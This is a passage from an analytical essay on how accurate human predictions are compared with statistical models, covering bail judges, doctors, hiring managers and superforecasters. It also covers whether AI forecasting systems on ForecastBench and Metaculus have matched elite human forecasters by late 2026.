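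Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, is more cautious. Researchers don't know what a decision-maker wants or everything they know, so he works out when the decisions can still reveal a mistake. The basic idea is that a judge who predicts accurately can be as strict or as lenient as they like, but shouldn't jail people from a safer group while releasing people from a riskier one, unless the judge cares about the difference between the groups for its own sake. The researcher must say in advance which differences a judge might care about.

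By this test, at least 20 percent of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes about risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That is far below the 90 percent from Angelova and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. Rambachan counts a judge only if no acceptable set of aims, combined with accurate predictions, could explain the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues count every judge whose released defendants did worse than defendants chosen by the score would have. A judge could easily do worse than the score without meeting Rambachan's criterion, so 20 percent is a minimum for the share who make systematic mistakes, not an estimate of how many could be more accurate.

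### Testing for heart attacks

An emergency doctor who suspects a heart attack can order tests for a blocked artery. Obermeyer, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, puts the share of wasted tests at up to 90 percent, while missed heart attacks remain the leading cause of malpractice claims. Missing a heart attack is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so a high share of negative tests doesn't prove bad judgment.

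In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) looked at which patients doctors tested, not just how many. They used a machine-learning model to estimate each patient's risk, then checked what happened to patients when doctors' decisions departed from that estimate. If the doctors knew something the model didn't, the low-risk patients they tested should have benefited, but those patients didn't. Doctors also left many patients with predictably high risk untested.

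The combination matters because financial incentives and fear of lawsuits can't easily explain it. A hospital that earns money from tests has a reason to test more people, and one short of money has a reason to test fewer, but both would do best to start with the patients at highest risk. The study therefore avoids the problem with the diagnostic rules discussed earlier, where the main difference between doctors and rules was the threshold for ordering a test.

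The selective labels problem arises again with untested patients, because a doctor may have had a good reason not to test them. The researchers therefore compared patients who arrived on shifts when doctors tested more with those who arrived when doctors tested less. Patients don't choose a shift by how often its doctors test, so the two groups should be much alike, and any difference in their outcomes should reflect the extra testing. The comparison confirmed both the overtesting and the undertesting.

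Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, especially chest pain. Simple formulas do well because they add up several cues, and a doctor who thinks mostly about chest pain neglects most of those cues.

### Managers who overrule hiring tests

Employers face the same gap in their records, since they never see how rejected applicants would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers could ignore the test's recommendation, and some did so much more often than others when faced with similar applicants. On average, managers who did so more often made worse hires, which suggests that they were not acting on real knowledge about the applicants.

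The study measured how long people stayed in the job, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016). That measure suits firms with high turnover, but managers might want other things too, and one who overruled the test to hire a brilliant worker who soon left would look like a poor judge. Managers who ignore tests may also be worse to work for, and the comparison cannot easily rule this out. Still, the result is in the same direction as the bail study's, in a very different job.

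### Gains in simulations and gains in practice

The New York figures are estimates of what would happen if a court followed a model completely, which no court did. The same is true of Angelova and colleagues' estimate that following the score would prevent about 300 offences a year in their city, worth about $2.8 million. Their larger figure, $58 million a year in recovered earnings and benefits from releasing about 1,950 more people, is more doubtful because it depends on the finding that the judges do worse than chance.

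In the hiring study, workers stayed about 15 percent longer after firms introduced the test, even though managers could still overrule it, according to ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, an article in the recruitment trade press. In Pennsylvania, where parole interviewers had predicted so badly in the 1970s, the parole board later adopted a forecasting tool. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* reports that the tool influenced the board's decisions and reduced both violent and non-violent crime. The same source also reports that a biased tool at a prison in upstate New York led to low-risk prisoners being wrongly denied parole.

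A tool can also change judges' decisions without improving their predictions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. She attributes this to a change in the consequences for the judge, who may find it easier to defend a release that goes wrong if the algorithm had advised it. Some errors that look like poor prediction in a simulation may therefore come from judges protecting themselves, and a more accurate forecast alone would not correct those.

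## Superforecasters: how much accuracy selection, training and teamwork add

The judges, doctors and managers in the earlier studies got their jobs without anyone checking how well they predict. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers score the probabilities that many people give for the same future events, so they can see how much better the most accurate people are than the rest.

### Tetlock's political experts

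The psychologist Philip Tetlock turned to forecasting tournaments after a long study of political experts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on matters such as the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Experts with a strong need for firm answers, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", did worse than the more tentative "foxes" and were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own field.

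In the study, specialising in a region seems to have added little to a general knowledge of politics. Gavin Leech, who went back to the book while writing a 2022 critique of the forecasting literature, found that the "dilettantes" in the main comparison were also experts with PhDs, answering questions outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than the experts. This is a narrower finding than the one many people remember, that experts know no more than the public. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes a passage in which Kahneman and Klein wrote that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible.

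The experts also had little reason to do their best. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation, and there were no public winners or losers. The study measured how well experts predict when they have little at stake, and Tetlock and colleagues say it was not designed to find out how well people can do.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for the same questions. According to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016), more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock had started with the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

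*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years and 199 questions. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time. The project averaged each person's Brier score over days as well as questions, so being right early improved the score. Scores use the 0 to 2 scale, where a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.50.

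Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, so they were not representative of the public. Each received $150 in the first year regardless of accuracy, so the main incentive to be accurate was a place on the leaderboard.

The project randomly assigned forecasters to receive training in probability or no training, and to work alone or in online teams whose members could share information and criticise each other's reasoning. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the project put the top 60 performers (about the top 2 percent) in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

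The table shows the second-year scores for questions that were open for at least a month. Lower is better.

| Brier score (0 to 2) | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

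Midway through the period when a question was open, training lowered the score of people working alone by about 8 percent, and working in a team lowered it by about 18 percent. Trained teams scored 28 percent lower than untrained individuals, and superforecasters scored 51 percent lower. The effect of training is small but seems real, since Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that a module taking less than an hour improved scores by 6 to 11 percent over all four years.

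Training and teamwork still improved accuracy after Mellers and colleagues controlled for how late people made their forecasts and how often they updated them. Within teams, people who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, although the correlation was only about .2.

### Talent, luck and good company

Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters*, report that superforecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row. If these 60 top performers had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. Their sustained accuracy is therefore good evidence of skill, and better than any available for Meehl's "best" clinicians, who seldom had a second test.

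It is weaker evidence of how much of the skill was there to begin with. When the project selected the superforecasters, it also gave them a title and 11 unusually able teammates, which could have hidden some falling back toward average accuracy. Nobody assigned people to the elite teams at random, so the 51 percent combines the effects of talent, training, good colleagues and perhaps the title itself. The 2015 paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Tetlock and colleagues proposed testing how ordinary forecasters would do if told they were exceptional.

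More accurate forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded in their thinking, and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. AI Impacts cites a statistical model that combines such traits with training and teamwork. The model's multiple correlation with accuracy is .64, so it accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

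### How far ahead superforecasters can see

Superforecasters' advantage is often expressed as lead time, but the published figures disagree. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, and attributed this to the 2015 paper. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives 300 days against 100, in a passage based on Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. The two comparisons may use different measures of accuracy, since the first concerns only how well forecasters separate events from non-events. I would not rely on either.

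In the 2014 table, superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, about the same as untrained individuals in the last week (0.26). The questions were open for at least a month, often several, so by this rough comparison the superforecasters were at least three weeks ahead.

The same table shows that 0.07, the superforecasters' second-year score in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, comes from the last week of a question, when the answer is often nearly settled. Over the middle weeks of that year they scored 0.19. The paper compares the 0.07 with a first-year score of 0.25, which makes their improvement look very large.

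In the slides *How much better can we get?*, Tetlock puts superforecasters' scores at about 0.14 and a typical forecaster's at about 0.39. Someone who always gave about 74% to the outcome that then happened would score 0.14. A score of 0.39 corresponds to about 56%, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

The project's winning entries were averages of many people's forecasts, which an algorithm then "extremized", or moved away from 50%. Extremizing can work without making the forecasts overconfident because each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows.

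Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Their average forecast is 70%, but someone with both pieces would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 each time, and get 49 to 9, or about 84%. An algorithm that squares the odds of the average forecast gives the same answer. If both people had read the same newspaper article, though, 70% would be right. How far the algorithm should move the average away from 50% therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which the project had to estimate from past questions.

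Tetlock and colleagues credit this kind of aggregation with a further gain of 35 percent over a plain average, compared with roughly 10 percent each for recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The best algorithm gave the correct outcome a probability above 50 percent in 86.2 percent of its daily forecasts. It was 60 percent more accurate than the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone.

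The largest single gain came from combining people's forecasts mathematically, much as Dawes's formulas did better than the judges who had chosen the cues. But according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, such algorithms have generally not improved superforecasters' accuracy by much, possibly because people in elite teams have already told each other most of what they know.

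### Less noise, less bias or more information

Superforecasters could be more accurate because they know more, because their probabilities are less consistently too high or too low, or because their probabilities contain less random variation. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a model to separate these three explanations. They illustrate it with forecasters who have to give the probability that a fair coin tossed twice will land heads both times.

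- A forecaster who sees the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. The forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome, so this is information.
- A forecaster who looks at some unrelated coin by mistake also swings between 0% and 50%. This variation has nothing to do with the outcome, so it is noise.
- A forecaster who sees nothing and wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time says 36% instead of 25%. This is bias.

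For real events, the model imagines a quantity Z that adds up every relevant signal, past and future, and the event happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster acts on a personal total X. With Z scaled to have a variance of 1, the three components are:

bias = mean of X − mean of Z

information = covariance of X and Z

noise = variance of X − covariance of X and Z

Information ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience. To estimate the components, the researchers have to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, since anyone aware of them would correct for them. Because the researchers worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, bias here means expecting too much or too little change.

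The next table compares untrained individuals with superforecasters on 140 questions, 30 days before each outcome was known. The Brier scores in this study are on the 0 to 1 scale.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 50% |
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 32% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Brier score (0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.08 | |

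About half of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise, a third from lower bias and a sixth from better information. The bias estimate is the least certain, with a 10 percent chance that superforecasters were no less biased. These shares are safer to use than the model's absolute figures, because the fitted model implies a score of about 0.25 for the untrained group, but that group scored 0.19.

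The same study also gives percentages for how far typical forecasters are from a perfect score, which nobody can reach. Removing all noise would cut their Brier score by about half, and removing all bias or supplying all missing information would each cut it by about a quarter. These percentages are often confused with the shares in the table, which describe a gain that people actually made.

Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although the project had designed it to reduce bias. The model counts overconfidence as noise, because adding random variation to sensible forecasts pushes them too close to 0 and 1, so warning people about overconfidence would show up as noise reduction. "Noise" is broader here than the disagreement that audits measure, and it may include systematic errors that the model fails to describe. Satopää and colleagues tested for this with simulated data and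 think it unlikely to explain the results, though they do not rule it out.

They attribute superforecasters' accuracy more to discipline than to brilliant interpretation of the news. A simple benchmark supports this. By the model's estimate, about a fifth of the possible changes in these 140 questions happened. Someone who said 20% every time, without reading any news, would have scored about 0.16, and someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.17. The untrained individuals, who had bachelor's degrees and up-to-date news, did worse, at 0.19. They would have done better by repeating one sensible number, the same lesson as in the head-to-head studies of clinicians and formulas. Superforecasters' scores were half the benchmark's, so they were clearly adding something to it.

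### The claim about intelligence analysts

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30 percent. It goes back to a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius, who wrote that the top forecasters had performed about 30 percent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. He cited a participant in the project and gave no details of the comparison.

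The study people usually cite for the claim came later. Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues compared forecasts on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, so he must have relied on partial results or something else. Goldstein's team found that the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the intelligence community's internal prediction market, with a Brier score of 0.15 compared with the market's 0.23.

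Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, object that this compared two methods of combining forecasts as much as two groups of people. The analysts traded in a prediction market, where prices depend on who trades, and this one seems to have had few trades. An algorithm combined the forecasts of the project's volunteers, weighting them by each forecaster's past accuracy and other traits, and then extremized the result. When the volunteers used a prediction market, they did only about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

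The study also did not test superforecasters separately. Good Judgment has since confirmed that the winning algorithm drew on thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. Goldstein's team picked the algorithm after seeing the results, although several others came within 2 percent of it. Good Judgment has some indirect evidence from a year later, when superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as the same algorithm. But the questions were different, and the comparison included no analysts.

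It is also unclear whether the analysts count as experts on these questions. Christian Ruhl, a co-author of a policy paper on forecasting, points out in the discussion under the critique that analysts specialise, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing at the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. Ruhl also suggests that people give secret information too much weight because it is secret. If so, access to it could make their forecasts somewhat worse.

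Comparing forecasters with the analysts' ordinary written reports is harder still, because the reports use words such as "likely" instead of numbers. In one study, five analysts read the reports and supplied the probabilities. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, found that the accuracy of these probabilities correlated almost perfectly (.98) with the accuracy of the readers' own forecasts. The figure is rough because there were only five readers, but it suggests that the study partly measured the readers' forecasting skill, not just the accuracy of the reports.

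I think the critique is right about the 30 percent. The evidence supports a weaker but still remarkable claim, that a well-aggregated crowd of volunteers with public information did at least as well as a market of analysts with secret information, and probably better.

Leech and Yagudin found few studies of any quality on experts in general. The best one showed health professionals and skilled forecasters performing about equally. The only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, which is unpublished, gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3 percent. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of this research did not include superforecasters. That is a fair objection, but it also means that evidence that superforecasters outperform experts is missing.

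### What selection cannot reveal

In the tournament, superforecasters, who had no access to secret information, scored 0.08 on questions where untrained volunteers scored 0.19 (on the 0 to 1 scale), so ordinary forecasters had at least that much room to improve using public information. Some of the difference came from gathering more of that information, and the rest from handling it more consistently. Typical experts probably have similar room to improve, given how Tetlock's specialists did against simple models, but nobody has put a large group of specialists through the same tournament with the same incentives.

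The results also apply to a particular kind of question. Most questions ran for weeks or months, and most ended with the status quo intact, which rewards people who are slow to expect change. That habit may make forecasts less accurate in a fast-moving field. In the longer-range tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2022, both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress.

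None of this shows how close superforecasters are to the best attainable accuracy. They qualify by ranking in the top 2 percent of their group, which they could do whether they were near the limit or far from it. AI systems have reportedly matched their accuracy on one set of questions, but both could still be far from the limit.

Satopää and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters' figures are roughly what people can achieve on these questions. People may be able to do better still, since a steadier forecaster with the same information would avoid the error reflected in the superforecasters' noise of 0.28. Their information score of 0.60 falls short of 1 partly because they missed evidence they could have found, and partly because some relevant events had not yet happened 30 days before the outcome. Only the first leaves room for improvement, but the model does not separate the two.

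## Whether AI systems have passed the best human forecasters

By December 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with elite human forecasters in the two main comparisons. If an AI system clearly beat superforecasters on the same questions using only public information, that would prove the superforecasters had fallen short of the accuracy attainable with that information. A tie proves much less, because both sides could be close to the limit or far below it.

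### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that asks AI systems for the probabilities of future events. Epoch AI points out that the answers therefore can't be in a system's training data. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, and two kinds of question count equally. A program generates the "dataset" questions from published series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The "market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on an event and the price serves as a probability.

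The human standard is the median forecast of superforecasters who answered a set of questions in mid-2024. The latest AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the institute adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty. To see how such an adjustment can work, suppose an older model scored 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.20 on the 2026 ones. If the model's forecasting ability has not changed, the new questions are harder by 0.05, and a new system that scores 0.16 on them would have an adjusted score of 0.11.

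But language models forecast less well as their training data ages, according to research cited in *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus. If the older model got worse for that reason, the adjustment would overstate how hard the new questions are and make the new systems look better than they are. The institute accepts that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time.

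In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The test estimates how often the superforecasters would lead by at least as much as they did if the system were equally accurate. This probability was 41 percent for the top system, from the British start-up Cassi, and 14 to 16 percent for three entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers usually require less than 5 percent before they call a difference real. But 15 percent corresponds to a human lead of about one standard error, so it is not strong evidence that a system is as accurate as the superforecasters.

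Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. As recently as April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put the superforecasters' Brier score on these questions at about 0.039 and the best AI system's at 0.059. At the start of the year, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds had extrapolated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would catch up overall in November 2026, give or take about a year.

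The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early December.

Earlier claims of parity used questions whose outcomes were already known. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes these claims as doubtful because a system searching for old news can accidentally find the outcome. In the study it ranks as the best of these, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters scored 0.111. The study's researchers found leaked information in 1.65 percent of the search results. They also ran a live test, but it had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices, not with superforecasters.

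### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, replied to the July announcement in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objected that AI systems keep improving while the human standard dates from a single exercise two years earlier. In that exercise, the superforecasters worked largely alone, had many questions and little time, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment says about eight people answered each question, whereas it normally uses teams of at least 16.

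This is a good objection to the claim that AI has matched the best people, since working in teams made forecasters more accurate in the Good Judgment Project's randomized experiments. It matters less for how far human accuracy falls short of what is attainable. If superforecasters do better in teams, their 2024 forecasts were less accurate than they could have been, however well the AI systems did. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier update on the benchmark, complained that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. That complaint hardly applies to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

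Good Judgment also suspects the top systems of copying market prices. When the institute gave models the current market price, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at .994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. A model can score well this way without any forecasting skill. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous author Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench forecasters in August 2026 and found none that beat the market price it had seen, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. Their tie on market questions may therefore mean only that both stayed near a good price.

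Cassi openly uses the market price. When its forecast differs a lot from that price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01, at a time when superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017.

A forecaster can score worse than the market price and still have information the price doesn't reflect, in which case combining the two forecasts would beat the price. Vaticinus Research tested for this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It found that frontier models added almost nothing across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters added roughly ten times as much in the one round with published human forecasts. This is an unreviewed preprint from a little-known group, and its comparison with superforecasters relies on a single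 round, but it is the most direct evidence for Good Judgment's suspicion.

An AI system that matches the market may not match superforecasters. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. For example, before the September 2025 cut, their probability of a cut stayed at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year.

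In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. Both scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, which was still undecided. The superforecasters had given the Democrats who won in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas a higher chance than the market had. Results in different states tend to swing together, so the 16 races are closer to one independent test than to 16.

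Good Judgment's remaining complaint is that the questions favour computers. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of numbers, and so do some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute agrees about the dataset questions and regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill. But dataset questions are still good evidence of how far human accuracy falls short of what is attainable, because if a computer forecasts more accurately by looking up more public data, people could have been more accurate with public information. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions, though the age of the human forecasts and the difficulty adjustment make that lead uncertain too.

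### Metaculus's professional forecasters

Metaculus has people and AI systems, or "bots", answer the same new questions, so their scores need no adjustment for question difficulty. Its ten professional forecasters ("Pros") have excellent records on the platform. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period, without access to the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team.

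The comparison uses the team's combined probability for the outcome that occurred:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. At −20, the bots typically assigned the actual outcome a probability of about 49% when the Pros assigned it 60%. At −1.25, the bots assigned it a little over 59%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest figure.

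| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

The bots made no clear progress over four seasons, then almost closed the gap with the Pros within a year. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, so either side could still have a modest lead. Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus for the claim that Pros beat bots "by a large margin" every quarter, which was true of 2024 and early 2025 but no longer is.

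Individual Pros have kept more of their lead. In the spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot, and in the summer four did. Combining forecasts seems to help bots more than Pros, perhaps because the Pros see each other's forecasts and so make similar mistakes.

As in a noise audit, disagreement is evidence of room for improvement, because when two equally accurate teams give different probabilities, the average of their forecasts will score better than either. In the spring season, the width of the confidence interval implies that the teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question. Averaging the forecasts of two equally good teams that disagree by that much gains about 0.4 points, equivalent to raising the probability of the actual outcome from 60% to 60.2%. This is a very small lower bound on the possible improvement, and it excludes every mistake that people and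 bots share.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people in third and fourth place.

An open contest is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros because nobody selects the human entrants or makes them answer every question. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, only 54 of the 1,130 people in the spring Cup forecast more than three quarters of the questions. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd, which put it in the top 3 percent overall but in the bottom half when compared with those 54. Entrants earn points question by question, so a program that answers every question has an advantage over a better forecaster who answers fewer.

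When several strong bots compete, one could easily finish first in a season by luck, even if the best people were slightly better. Bots taking three of the top five places is harder to explain by luck than a single win, but it is still only one season's result. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens such successes to exhibition matches.

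Betting profits are harder still to interpret, because a profit shows only that a trader did better than the people on the other side of the bets, and people hear about the accounts that grew enormously but seldom about those that lost everything. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats large profits as the sign that AI has overtaken the best people. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, although his firm did not make the top five in the September Cup.

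### How the AI forecasters work

The leading systems use general-purpose language models and add a program that directs their work. For its ForecastBench entry at the start of 2026, xAI gave its Grok model the question and tools for searching the web and running calculations, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's system takes more steps:

1. It breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them.
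2. It retrieves recent material and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.
5. On market questions, a model reconsiders the forecast if it is far from the market price.

In a live test of AIA Forecaster, removing the search tool made the Brier score 3.6 times as bad. Some systems draw on much more than a news search. Mantic, another British start-up, gives its system paid datasets that ordinary models can't easily reach. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels.

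Breaking up the question helps the system find facts that a single search would miss. It may also reduce noise if it makes the system follow the same steps every time, such as working out how often similar events have happened. That would be the same advantage a formula has over a clinician who weighs each file differently.

A model's answers to the same question vary somewhat between runs, and averaging several of them reduces this noise. Averaging different models also cancels some of their individual mistakes, and it can add information if the models have found different facts. In Metaculus's spring season, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, because averaging cannot remove the errors that weak bots share.

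Some developers also recalibrate the final probability. If events that a system gave a 90% chance have happened only 80% of the time, the program lowers future 90% forecasts to about 80%. This adds no information about the event, but it improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Cassi leaves this step out because it finds that current models are already well calibrated. Its check against the market price does add information from the bettors.

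Nobody has divided the AI systems' gains among these steps the way Satopää and colleagues divided the superforecasters' advantage. In an autumn 2025 survey of developers, bots that used more research sources tended to score higher (correlation .42). Metaculus tested 33 features in its spring 2026 survey and found that none had a statistically significant relation to the score after correcting for the number of tests.

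*Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take the author a week. The author now thinks human judgment matters less in forecasting than it seemed, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. On this view, much of the room for improvement on ordinary questions comes from public facts that people could find if they had time to look.

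The AI systems still can't read some web pages that people can, and they are sometimes overconfident or make mistakes with probabilities. Developers can probably correct some of these flaws. If a system is already level with the best people despite them, correcting them should put it ahead, though no controlled comparison has confirmed this yet. A lead would be much better evidence than the present tie that the best human forecasters fall short of what is attainable.

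### Conditional and long-range questions

Most of this evidence concerns what will happen within weeks or months, but decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts at the institute expected steady improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Cassi disagrees, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, and already sells conditional forecasts to institutions. Sales are poor evidence of accuracy, and the institute was still working on a benchmark that could test Cassi's claim.

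Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show a decision-maker what a policy would cause. For example, a weak economy may help the opposition win an election and then persist afterwards. A forecaster can therefore correctly expect a weak economy if the opposition wins, without thinking that the opposition would cause it. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Unlike with a real election, researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

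Long-range forecasts are hard to test because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but most of the questions resolved so far have been short-range. Testing a model on past events and telling it to disregard the outcomes is not a reliable substitute. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which the Brier scores of models given this instruction differed by 52 percent from those of models that had no information about the outcomes.

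AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress, as superforecasters and experts did in the tournament that began in 2022. Astral Codex Ten lists a series of forecasts that were too low, including one from the summer of 2026, when the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Events given a 5 percent chance should sometimes happen, and successes in AI tend to cluster, so the misses may amount to one large error rather than many. But if people and AI systems both rely on the past pace of change, they can be equally accurate on most questions and still both underestimate AI progress.

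## How close the best predictions are to the ceiling

Suppose half the events in a forecasting contest have a true chance of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. A perfect forecaster gives exactly these probabilities, but the less likely outcome still occurs in a tenth of the events on average, so the expected Brier score (0 to 1, lower is better) is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Nobody can do better in the long run, so 0.09 is the ceiling on accuracy. Forecasting 0.5 for every event scores 0.25, which is 0.16 worse than the ceiling. A person who scores 0.12 has closed 0.13 of that gap, or 81 percent.

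The other 0.03 is the average squared difference between that person's probabilities and the true chances. Its square root is about 0.17, so the person might say 73% for events whose true chance is 90%.

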